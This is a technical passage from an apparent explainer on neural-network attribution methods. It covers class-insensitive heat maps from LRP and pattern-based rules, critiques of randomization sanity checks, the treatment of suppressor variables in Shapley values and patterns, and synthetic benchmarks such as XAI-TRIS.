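The *random-logit test* compares the heat map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. A logit is a class score before the network converts it into a probability. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the z⁺-rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image were visually indistinguishable.

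For the randomization test, Sixt and colleagues followed the procedure of Adebayo and colleagues, starting with the last layer and working toward the first. Randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a map, so they also compared the original with the inverted map and reported the higher similarity. Maps from the same methods stayed almost unchanged even after some of the convolutional layers had random weights. Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the earlier study's code that had kept the maps from Guided Backpropagation identical when early layers changed.

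The third test, *cosine similarity convergence*, measures the collapse directly. The researchers replaced the scores at a chosen layer with lists of random numbers, ran each list backward through the network, and measured the cosine similarity between the results in each layer. A similarity of 1 means that two results point in the same direction. Five random lists per image gave 1,000 comparisons.

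| Method | Behavior in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| z⁺-rule, PatternNet | Fastest convergence |
| PatternAttribution | Slower, but still exponential |
| z-rule (gradient times input) | No convergence |
| DeepLIFT | No convergence |

All methods except the last two reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Even in the six-layer network, the median for the z⁺-rule exceeded 0.999999, so the effect does not require a very deep network.

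*DeepLIFT* passes back differences between the activations for the actual input and those for a reference input, such as a blurred image. It keeps positive and negative scores separate, but a negative weight can turn one kind into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicts.

For the pattern methods, the random-logit and cosine tests provide the clearest evidence, because they leave the trained network, and therefore its patterns, unchanged.

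Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers had not widely noticed the problem. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually show one object per image, so a map that doesn't depend on the class still highlights the right area. Researchers can also easily blame the network for a strange explanation when nobody knows the correct one. In some applications, only low-level features may matter. For example, local signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan rarely compete with evidence for another class.

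### Partial remedies

PatternNet is the easiest method to defend against this criticism. Sixt and colleagues concede that convergence to a single direction might be desirable if that direction is the signal. But an image can contain signals for several classes. In the two-class example above, PatternNet's common direction describes how the data vary but does little to explain why one class scores higher than the other.

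Some changes to the backward rules make heat maps more sensitive to the class. One hybrid uses the z-rule in the dense layers and a converging rule in the convolutional layers. With this hybrid on VGG-16, randomizing the weights changes the map, but Sixt and colleagues found that the change mainly rescales regions whose fine structure stays the same. The scores from the dense layers set the brightness of each region, and the convolutional layers determine the details within it. The hybrid did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, because that network's last convolutional layers mix information from the whole image.

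Contrastive methods compare the evidence for a class with the evidence against it. Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen one. Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation instead changes the rule in the last layer to include negative weights. Both increase class sensitivity but leave the rule in the lower layers unchanged, so additional dense layers could still remove the class information. Explaining the difference between two scores worked perfectly in the linear example because no further layers followed.

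### Disputes over the randomization test

Several of LRP's developers responded by questioning the randomization test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the randomization test with a patch-removal test, which replaces parts of an image with a blurred copy. Guided Backpropagation had done poorly under randomization, but in the patch-removal test it and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

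Part of the gap comes from how the test measures similarity. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, and random noise brings that covariance close to zero. A method that returned new random noise each time would therefore score very well. Binder and colleagues argue that noise in gradients raises their scores in the same way, so the test cannot distinguish sensitivity to the weights from noise.

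They also show that randomizing the upper layers does not erase what the lower layers detect. If the lower layers do not respond to an area of grass, a faithful map should leave it blank whatever the upper weights are. Strong activations also tend to remain influential when the weights above them are random. Suppose two groups of activations are equal in size but differ in strength by a factor of 10, and the stronger group contributes positively to a neuron. By their theorem, the weaker group contributes more in only about 3% of random draws of the weights. In networks with skip connections, randomizing a single layer may hardly change the output, so a faithful explanation should hardly change either.

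Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's parameters should affect its explanations, but they recommend using randomization as a yes-or-no test rather than to rank the methods that pass. This restriction is reasonable, but it doesn't weaken most of the evidence for rank-1 convergence. Noise can explain why gradient maps have low similarity, but not why the z⁺-rule's maps for two classes are almost identical. Shared activations explain some of the overlap between classes, yet DeepLIFT uses the same activations and produces different maps.

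Other studies found that the verdict depends on the setup:

- Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Both the ordinary gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this modified test.
- Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that all the methods they tested that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to random weights, as was DeepLIFT.
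- According to Binder and colleagues, Integrated Gradients failed in the original study because the comparison ignored the signs of the scores. It passes when the signs are included.

The test is still used, with these qualifications. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which introduces a new variant of LRP, applies it to VGG-16 as a complementary diagnostic and cites its shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers randomization tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

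### A heat map that finds the right object

Arras, Osman and Samek objected more directly, using CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark in which a network answers questions about pictures of simple objects. They found that the z⁺-rule highlighted the objects each question was about, and suggested that rank-1 convergence may dominate only in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. They compared 1,000 heat maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere". The maps looked the same for both answers, but the highlighted regions changed when they changed the question.

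The network's design explains both results. It combines an encoding of the question with the image features before its final layers, so the question affects the activations at each position. The heat map can highlight the relevant object from these activations without using any information about the answer. If someone changed the last layer so that the network answered "sphere" instead of "cube", the explanation would stay the same. A benchmark that only checks whether the heat map highlights the right object cannot detect this failure.

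### Does Deep Taylor Decomposition justify the rules?

Deep Taylor Decomposition has been cited as a theoretical basis for the rules used in LRP and PatternAttribution. Sixt and Landgraf argue that it cannot provide one because it places too few restrictions on the root point, the reference input with which the method compares each neuron's input.

If the root points stay constant while the input changes slightly, the whole decomposition reduces to the gradient multiplied by x − x₀. The decomposition was partly meant to be more stable than the gradient, so in this case it loses most of that advantage. If the root points move with the input, the scores also depend on how they move. The theory does not restrict this movement, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation.

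Explaining the network one layer at a time also does not enlarge the linear region in which the root points have to lie. Sixt and Landgraf tested whether root points lie in this region, using 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained network with three layers of 10 neurons. Points in the same region must have the same gradient, but for one common LRP rule, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input. In 13.9% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root point as at the input, so comparing the two could not explain the output. A test on a single untrained network does not show how often these failures happen in practice, but it is enough to refute a general guarantee that root points lie in the required region.

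PatternAttribution belongs to the second case. Its root point, x₀ = x − a(w·x), moves with the input. Any vector u with w·u = 1 could replace the pattern a and still give a root, so Deep Taylor Decomposition provides no reason to prefer the pattern. The pattern is preferred because it makes the residual uncorrelated with the neuron's output. This requirement applies to one neuron at a time and does not ensure that the scores still depend on the class after many layers.

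## Should an attribution credit an input that says nothing about the target?

In the toy model, PatternAttribution gives the suppressor x₂ no credit, although the model cannot compute its output without x₂. Researchers disagree about whether this is correct. Some want an explanation to identify the inputs that carry information about the target (the quantity the model has to predict), while others want it to identify the inputs the model's output depends on.

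### The statistical association property

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues define a minimum requirement, the *statistical association property*, which an attribution method has if every input it marks as important is statistically associated with the target. The gradient, the z-rule and Integrated Gradients all lack it, because they give x₂ a nonzero score in the toy model. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient, because it allows a method to give associated inputs a score of zero, and even a method that returned only zeros would pass.

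One argument against crediting such an input is based on the purposes of explanations. One purpose is to check a model against expert knowledge. A radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis if the heat map marked tissue that she also considers cancerous, and distrust it if the map marked tissue unrelated to cancer. But a good model may need the unrelated tissue to cancel noise, and if the map marks that tissue, the radiologist would reject the model for the wrong reason.

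Another purpose of attribution is to find confounders, which influence both the inputs and the target. If a watermark appears mostly on images of one class, a network can use it as a shortcut and will fail on images without it. *Feature salience* points out that a watermark unrelated to the class may also get a high score, because the network subtracts it from the pixels it covers. Such a network can remain as accurate when the watermark disappears. For example, the toy model still recovers y perfectly if e is always zero. The two networks need different treatment, but readers cannot distinguish them from a heat map that marks the watermark in both.

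A similar ambiguity affects discrimination audits. A hiring model with a nonzero weight on sex may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another input.

Haufe and colleagues also consider using attributions for scientific discovery and for advice on what to change. A researcher who looks for the causes of a disease among the highest-scoring inputs may pursue a suppressor that has no connection to the disease. A patient who changes a suppressor may change the model's prediction without changing the disease. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen call credit for suppressors a false positive in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025).

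### The case for reporting suppressors

Leaving out a suppressor is a mistake if the attribution is meant to show what the model does. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations outside the computer. In the toy model, raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed always lowers the output by 1.

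An example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, shows how much can depend on a suppressor. A patient has eaten breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and is independent of breakfast, so C is a suppressor.

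Suppose the reading is 130. If C is 20, the formula gives an average of 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, and the probability of diabetes is above 99%. If C is 100, the averages are 125 and 165, and the probability is below 0.1%. Two patients with the same reading get opposite diagnoses because of what they ate. If one of them misremembers breakfast, the diagnosis may be wrong, and a doctor who saw a score of zero for breakfast would have no reason to ask about it again.

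Martin and Haufe use the example to warn about the opposite mistake. A standard attribution method gives a large breakfast a negative score, which a reader could take to mean that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. Both mistakes are real risks. The score correctly describes how the prediction changes with C when the glucose reading is fixed, but it is wrong if read as the effect of breakfast on the body.

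The statistical association property can also hide faults in a badly trained model. If training went wrong and the output were just x₂, a method with the property would have to give x₂ a score of zero, although nothing else affects the output. A developer who wants to find such a fault needs a method without the property. Haufe and colleagues partly accept this point. They mention developers who want a list of every feature the model uses so that they can remove the rest, and they conclude that no single explanation can meet every need.

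### Changing the world and changing the input

Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In one example, x₁ = y − x₂, and the model adds the two inputs to recover y. They observe that intervening on x₂ would not change the output. This appears to contradict Janzing and colleagues because the two groups have different interventions in mind.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real features of an object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. In the example of Haufe and colleagues, if the real x₂ rises by 1, x₁ falls by 1 and the output stays the same. But if someone enters a value of x₂ that is 1 too high, x₁ stays the same and the output rises by 1. The first change matters to someone who wants to know how the model behaves as lighting, age or diet varies, and the second to someone worried about a broken sensor or a typing error.

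The second kind of change can produce an input that could occur. In the original toy data, raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed gives the same values as raising e by 1 and lowering y by 1, so the output should fall by 1. The input x₂ is informative about y only when x₁ is also known.

### True to the model or true to the data?

The same dispute arose over *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when that input is revealed, averaged over all orders of revealing the inputs one at a time. The expected output depends on the distribution assumed for the unrevealed inputs. The *interventional* version draws them from their usual distribution, regardless of the revealed values. The *observational* version draws them from their distribution given the revealed values, so revealing one input also changes the expectation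 for inputs correlated with it.

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version with a model that outputs x₁ regardless of x₂. Suppose the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is then ½, so the output for the input (1, 1) is ½ above average. The interventional version attributes all of this difference to x₁. The observational version attributes ¼ to each input, because the value of x₂ also determines the value of x₁.

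Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application, using examples from loans and cancer genetics.

The loan experiment used a logistic regression trained to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, it ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used interventional Shapley values. This follows almost directly from the mathematics, because the interventional Shapley value in a linear model is wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the input's average, and this is exactly how much the score changes when the input is set to its average. The experiment measures predicted risk, not actual risk, which is appropriate for an applicant who wants to get a loan approved under this particular model.

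In the genetic experiment, Chen and colleagues started with measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a linear model with a penalty that forces many weights to zero. Such a model tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one because it also gives credit to correlated genes that the model left out.

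They also found that a penalty that spreads the weights over correlated genes made the interventional ranking about as successful as the observational one. The model took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours.

Neither experiment settles what to do about suppressors. The ideal weights in the genetic simulation are zero for all genes except the 40 that produce the response, so the data contain no suppressor for an ideal model to use. An attribution that is true to the data in Chen and colleagues' sense can still lack the statistical association property. Suppose y and e in the toy model are normally distributed with variance 1, and the input is again (2.5, 2). Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 0 to 1.25, and learning x₂ then lowers it to 0.5. Learning x₂ first leaves it at 0. The observational value of x₂ is the average of its two effects, (−0.75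 + 0)/2 = −0.375.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, interventional | 2.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, observational | 0.875 | −0.375 | 0.5 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Martin and Haufe propose *cc-Shapley*, which evaluates an input by treating the other revealed inputs as if someone had set them by hand. In the table, x₂ is assumed to be a cause of x₁. Setting x₁ by hand cuts its connection to both y and x₂, so x₂ no longer helps to predict y. The method needs a causal diagram, which generally cannot be inferred from the data alone. In this example, its scores also no longer add up to the output.

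### An input that the model never reads

Patterns have the opposite problem with inputs that are correlated with the output but have no effect on it. Take a model with the weights w = (1, 0), so that its output is x₁. Both inputs have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula for the pattern gives

- cov[x]w = (1, 0.8)
- w·cov[x]w = 1
- a = (1, 0.8)

The pattern gives x₂ almost as much credit as x₁, although changing x₂ cannot affect the output. PatternAttribution gives (1, 0) because the weight on x₂ is zero.

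Chen and colleagues used health records from 25,535 people to train a model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but when they included it in the explanation, observational Shapley values gave it credit because it correlates with inputs the model uses.

This kind of credit is misleading about how the model calculates its output, but it can reveal that the model relies on substitutes for an input. If a bank removes a protected attribute from its data and the model's output still varies with that attribute, the relationship appears in the pattern but not in the weights. The variation alone does not prove discrimination, since the attribute may be correlated with legitimate reasons for a decision.

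### Inputs that matter only together

A more serious objection to the statistical association property is that some inputs are informative only in combination. Suppose a disease occurs when a person has exactly one of two genetic variants, and each variant is present in half of the population, independently of the other. Half of the people with the first variant have the disease, and so do half of the people without it. The same is true of the second variant. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, although together they determine it. A method with the property would have to give both variants a score of zero.

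This is awkward because Haufe and colleagues cite unknown interactions between genes as something explanations might help discover. Searches found no direct published reply to their paper from outside the group. Martin and Haufe do raise the problem, and they conclude that measuring inputs one at a time is not enough. Their example, the product of two random bits, illustrates the point if the bits are −1 and 1, but not with the printed values of 0 and 1. cc-Shapley credits both genetic variants, so it lacks the property as originally defined.

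The suppressor x₂ in the toy model is associated with the target once the other inputs are known. A repair that accepts any input meeting this condition would therefore accept suppressors again.

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, offer a way to separate the cases. They take the predictive power lost when one removes an input and fits the best possible model to the rest, and split it into three parts: what the input predicts alone, what it adds through interactions, and what it adds or duplicates because it depends statistically on other inputs. They count as an interaction any part of the best prediction that a sum of separate functions of the inputs cannot reproduce.

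Their formulas give x₂ the following shares of the target's variance in the three examples. In the toy model, y and e have variance 1. In the example with the unread input, the target is x₁.

| Example | Loss without x₂ | Alone | Interaction | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor in the toy model | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One of two genetic variants | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unread input, correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | −0.64 |

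The suppressor and the genetic variant are both useless alone, but the suppressor helps through its dependence on x₁ and the variant through an interaction. The unread input is informative but adds nothing that x₁ doesn't already contain. König and colleagues show that interactions and dependence can also cancel exactly, so the total loss may look the same as for two independent inputs whose effects add up.

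The decomposition describes the relationships in the data, as captured by the best possible predictor, but does not show how a particular network calculates its output. Still, it suggests that much of the dispute comes from using a single number to represent several different contributions.

### What the weight, the pattern and their product measure

For a linear model, each of the three quantities has an exact meaning:

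| Quantity | What it measures | Toy model | Unread input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight wᵢ | Change in the output when only this input rises by 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Pattern aᵢ | Average change in this input when the output rises by 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) |
| Product wᵢaᵢ | Share of the output's variance that the term wᵢxᵢ accounts for | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The weight measures sensitivity and the pattern measures covariation. Their product is nonzero only for an input that has both, which makes it the strictest of the three. It gives no credit to a suppressor or an unread input, but it also cannot distinguish them from each other or from an input whose weight and pattern are both zero. A reader who sees only (1, 0) does not learn that an error in x₂ would affect the toy model's prediction but not the other model's.

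The last interpretation follows from the formula for the pattern, aᵢ = cov[xᵢ, ŷ]/var[ŷ], which makes the product wᵢaᵢ equal to cov[wᵢxᵢ, ŷ]/var[ŷ]. These shares add up to 1, but an individual share can be negative or greater than 1.

Regression analysts similarly compare an input's weight with its *structure coefficient*, which is the input's correlation with the model's prediction, or the pattern entry on a standardized scale. According to *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients*, a high standardized weight with a low structure coefficient indicates suppression, and a low weight with a high structure coefficient indicates that the input overlaps with others. The paper cites earlier advice to consider both sets of numbers. This advice also makes sense for explaining a linear model, because the weight and the pattern together distinguish cases in which their product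 can be the same.

### The output, the label and the choice of data

The statistical association property refers to the true target, whereas the pattern measures how each input covaries with the model's output. The two criteria agree in the toy model only because the output equals y. The filter (1, −0.5) leaves half of the distractor in the output, so x₂ covaries with the output even though it is independent of y. Both the pattern and PatternAttribution then give x₂ a nonzero score, so neither has the statistical association property for this model.

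This can be an advantage. If a faulty model returned x₂, the pattern would be (1, 1), and PatternAttribution would give all the credit to x₂. Both would correctly show that the output varies with an input unrelated to the target. One would have to compare x₂ with the labels to learn that it is unrelated to the target.

The pattern also depends on the data used to estimate it. If a second hospital used the model with weights (1, 0), but the correlation between the inputs there were −0.8, the pattern would change from (1, 0.8) to (1, −0.8), even though x₂ would still have no effect on the model. PatternAttribution would remain (1, 0) here, but it can also change with the data. For the toy filter, independent inputs with equal variance give a pattern of (½, −½) and a PatternAttribution of (½, ½), so x₂ receives half of the credit. A pattern therefore describes a model together with a dataset,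 and one computed from training images may not describe what happens after deployment.

### Why none of these quantities establishes a cause

Even a correct pattern does not show what would happen if someone intervened. In the toy data, y produces part of x₁, so changing x₁ would not change y, even though x₁ has a nonzero weight and a nonzero pattern entry. Similarly, a symptom is associated with a disease and may be essential to diagnosing it, but treating the symptom can change the model's prediction without curing the patient. The statistical association property would not prevent someone from mistaking the symptom for a cause.

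In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions brain recordings allow. They call a feature of the recording relevant in *encoding* if it depends on the experimental condition when considered alone, and relevant in *decoding* if it still depends on the condition given all the other features. For linear models of normally distributed data, the pattern of an optimal filter corresponds to relevance in encoding, and the filter itself to relevance in decoding.

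The conclusions also depend on whether the experiment studies stimuli or responses. In a stimulus experiment, the condition comes before the brain activity, and researchers can assign it at random. In a response experiment, the condition is something the person does afterward, such as moving a hand. The following rules assume that variables are statistically independent only when the causal structure makes them so.

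| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | Stimulus experiment | Response experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effect of the stimulus, direct or indirect | Possible cause of the response |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Not an effect | Not a cause |

"Direct" is relative to the recorded features. Relevance in decoding alone is inconclusive in both kinds of experiment. A suppressor can be relevant without being an effect of the stimulus. If the stimulus affects one region, which in turn affects another, a decoder given the first region's activity may not need the second's, even though both are effects of the stimulus.

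If researchers assign the stimulus at random, a feature that depends on the stimulus must be an effect of it. Without random assignment, encoding alone cannot establish an effect. In a response experiment, for example, a hidden process may influence both the feature and the response. The inference that random assignment allows does not automatically apply to a trained model's pattern, because the pattern measures covariation with the model's output, not with the stimulus.

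Weichwald and colleagues consider the relevance of suppressors in decoding informative rather than a defect, because it can reveal something about causal structure when analysts combine it with an encoding model. They prefer to say that suppressors provide "brain state context". They applied the rules to electrical brain recordings from 18 men who were told to rest or to plan a reaching movement. The comparison suggested that the instruction directly affected rhythms over the sensorimotor areas, the visual areas, or both. Other regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex, seemed to respond only through other brain processes. Neither type of model alone could have supported this distinction.

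Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that disagreements about explanations generally come from leaving the causal question unstated. In his scheme, a question about bias in the environment requires a causal model of the world, and a question about a network's internal mechanisms requires a causal model of the network. The model of the network is much easier to obtain, because the network's calculations are fully known, even if there are too many for a person to follow, and anyone with access to the network can change an input and observe the result. The model of the world usually has to be inferred from incomplete data. Karimi's proof that the true causal model would answer both kinds of question assumes that there are no hidden confounders, which is rarely guaranteed for collections of photographs or medical records.

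## Tests on data where the informative inputs are known

A network that recognizes birds in photographs may rely on the bird, the branch under it or the sky behind it, so the correct attribution is unknown and an outline of the bird is not a reliable substitute. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives this as a reason for testing attribution methods on synthetic images. Researchers who build the data decide which inputs depend on the class, and can then check whether a method credits only those inputs.

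Most of the tests that include suppressors come from one research group. Stefan Haufe, who helped derive the pattern formula, is an author of nearly all of them, and their ground truth generally follows his group's view that a suppressor should receive no attribution.

### Two inputs with correlated noise

The smallest case is the two-class problem with Gaussian noise that Wilming and colleagues solved with algebra alone. The classes, y = 1 and y = −1, are equally common, and the inputs are

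x₁ = y + η₁, x₂ = η₂.

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Only x₁ depends on the class.

When two classes have normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the most accurate classifier is linear, and its weights are Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class means. The means here are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so only the first column of Σ⁻¹ matters:

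- Σ has the rows (s₁², c s₁s₂) and (c s₁s₂, s₂²).
- The first column of Σ⁻¹ is proportional to (s₂², −c s₁s₂).
- Dividing by s₂² gives weights proportional to (1, −c s₁/s₂).

The best estimate of η₁ from x₂ is (c s₁/s₂)x₂, which the classifier subtracts from x₁. Wilming and colleagues calculated what each explanation method returns for this classifier.

| Method | What it measures | Credits x₂ when c ≠ 0? |
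|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | Weight | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Weight times distance from the baseline | Yes |
| Shapley values of the output, interventional or observational | Change in the expected output | Yes |
| Removal or shuffling of an input | Increase in the error | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output when one input is set by hand | Yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | Yes |
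| Pattern, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Covariance with the output, alone or times the weight | No |
| Marginal plot | Average output among examples that share a value of the input | No |
| FIRM | Spread of the marginal plot | No |

For example, if both standard deviations are 1 and c is 0.8, the weights are proportional to (1, −0.8). The point on the decision boundary nearest to the input (1, 0) is (0.39, 0.49), so the counterfactual explanation changes x₂ almost as much as x₁. With the weights scaled to length 1, shuffling x₂ raises the squared error by a third as much as shuffling x₁ does.

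The marginal plot shows how a method can avoid crediting x₂. Among examples with the same x₂, the average of x₁ is (c s₁/s₂)x₂. The classifier subtracts this amount, so its average output is zero for every value of x₂.

Whether a method credits x₂ depends on whether it considers x₂ alone or together with x₁. Wilming and colleagues attribute the success of the methods in the last three rows to their use of the data's statistics, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because observational Shapley values also use the correlation between the inputs and still credit x₂.

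The example has a clear answer because x₂ is completely independent of the class. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors often contain a little of the signal, and that the correct score is then unclear.

### Linear images with a known suppressor

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, extended the idea to images of 8 × 8 pixels. They generated each image as

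x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η.

The class label y is 1 or −1, ρ is a random number independent of y, and η is noise correlated between pixels. The signal pattern a has one blob in the upper left corner and another of the opposite sign in the lower left. The distractor pattern d has blobs in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore contains no information about the class, but a classifier can use it to remove the distractor from the upper left.

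The researchers set the signal strength λ₁ to five values from 0 to 0.08 and divided the remaining weight equally between distractor and noise. At each strength they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. They fitted logistic regression in two ways, with a standard statistics library and as a single-layer neural network. At the highest signal strength, both classified nearly all images correctly.

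Pixels count as informative where a is not zero. The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel ranks above a randomly chosen uninformative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A second score is the share of informative pixels among those above a threshold, which is set so that at least 90% of the uninformative pixels fall below it. This score is largely unaffected by informative pixels that rank low, because a classifier may not need every informative pixel.

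| Method | AUROC of the average heat map |
|---|---|
| Linear pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Highest, close to 1 at the strongest signal |
| Correlation of each pixel with the output | Next highest, but more variable |
| SHAP, Deep Taylor Decomposition, LRP | Intermediate |
| LIME, two versions of shuffling | Level off near 0.6 |

On single images, PatternNet and PatternAttribution again ranked first among the neural-network methods, followed by the gradient. In a harder version, the signal appeared only in the upper left corner, where the distractor covered it completely. The pattern methods still ranked first, while the second score fell considerably for methods that assign importance to suppressors.

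LRP and the shuffling methods wrongly gave the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, more credit than the lower left corner, which contains only the signal. PatternAttribution gave relatively little credit to the upper left blob because it multiplies the pattern by the weights, and a classifier can rely more on the cleaner lower left blob.

These results confirm that the formula works with a limited sample, but the test could hardly have favored another method, because the linear pattern estimates a and the pixels counted as informative are those where a is not zero. The network also has only one layer and no ReLUs, so the test does not involve patterns chained across layers.

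Wilming and colleagues noticed that the heat maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution for single images closely matched the average maps and barely resembled the images. This is unavoidable with a single linear layer, because the map for every image is the same fixed vector multiplied by a number. This isn't a problem here, since the informative pixels are the same in every image.

### XAI-TRIS

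Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark that mostly requires nonlinear models. Its images measure 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes familiar from the game Tetris. Only the T and L shapes appear. The benchmark has four tasks:

| Task | What distinguishes the classes | Difference in a single pixel's average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T in the upper left or an L in the lower right, added to the background | Yes |
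| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but multiplied with the background | None, if the background averages zero |
| Rigid | A T or an L at any position, in one of four rotations | Very small |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, with equal signs in one class and opposite signs in the other | None |

XOR stands for "exclusive or". In this task, each of the two shapes is either brighter or darker than the background. Neither shape gives any information about the class without the other, as with the two genetic variants in the disease example.

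Each task comes with three types of background. The first is white noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel. The second is blurred white noise, so pixels outside a shape share noise with pixels inside it and can act as suppressors. The third consists of ImageNet photographs.

Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination and trained three models: logistic regression for the linear task, a network with four dense layers, and a convolutional network with four blocks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 filters. They chose the signal strength for each combination so that average accuracy reached at least 80%. They compared 16 explanation methods with four baselines that ignore the model: random numbers, the image itself, and the Sobel and Laplace edge-detection filters.

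They scored the absolute values of the heat maps in three ways:

- *Precision* takes as many top-ranked pixels as the answer key contains and measures the share that belong to it.
- The *earth mover's distance* is the least effort needed to rearrange the heat map into the answer key, as if it were a pile of earth. Clark and colleagues divide it by the longest distance in the image and subtract the result from 1, so that higher is better.
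- *Importance mass accuracy* is the share of the total importance that falls on pixels in the key.

The last score is easy to interpret but cannot be compared between tasks. In the linear task the two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels before their edges are softened, so a random map would score about 0.13. The rigid task's smaller shapes cover only 64 pixels, which lowers the random score to about 0.02.

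### Where the pattern methods succeeded and failed

Clark and colleagues found no method that was best throughout. They published the scores as box plots, which show the following rankings:

| Task | PatternNet and PatternAttribution | Other methods and edge detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Strong; PatternAttribution had the best importance mass accuracy on white noise for logistic regression and the dense network | Mostly similar to one another |
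| Multiplicative | Better than in the rigid task, but without a general lead | More variable than in the linear task |
| Rigid | Worse than with shapes in fixed positions | On blurred noise, the Laplace filter ranked first for the dense network and almost first for the convolutional one |
| XOR | Best overall for the dense network; the convolutional networks needed for these methods did not train reliably | On blurred noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all methods |

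Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP mostly had similar scores within a given task and network. In an earlier version with 8 × 8 images, PatternNet and PatternAttribution did not beat the other methods in most settings, and the Laplace filter scored best on the rigid task with both networks.

The success on XOR is surprising for a method based on covariance, because no pixel covaries with the label. Applying the linear formula to the output of a perfect classifier, as if the whole network were a single neuron, would produce a blank map.

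PatternNet escapes this problem because it uses the covariance with hidden neurons. Let p and q be the signs of the two shapes, each 1 or −1, and let e be a distractor that averages zero. The inputs are

x₁ = p + e, x₂ = q, x₃ = e.

A hidden neuron with the filter (1, 1, −1) computes p + q and is active only when both signs are positive. A second neuron with the opposite filter detects two negative signs, and together they distinguish equal signs from unequal ones. For the first neuron, w·x is 2 whenever it is active and averages zero over all inputs. The average of xy over the active inputs is (2, 2, 0), and dividing by its product with the filter, 4, gives

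a₊ = (½, ½, 0).

Both informative inputs receive credit and the suppressor receives none, although no input is associated with the label by itself.

The XOR answer key also contradicts the statistical association property. Clark and colleagues say that their key matches this criterion in every task with fixed positions, but a method with the property would have to assign zero to every pixel in XOR. The key is instead based on how the researchers constructed the images, which makes more sense for inputs that matter only in combination.

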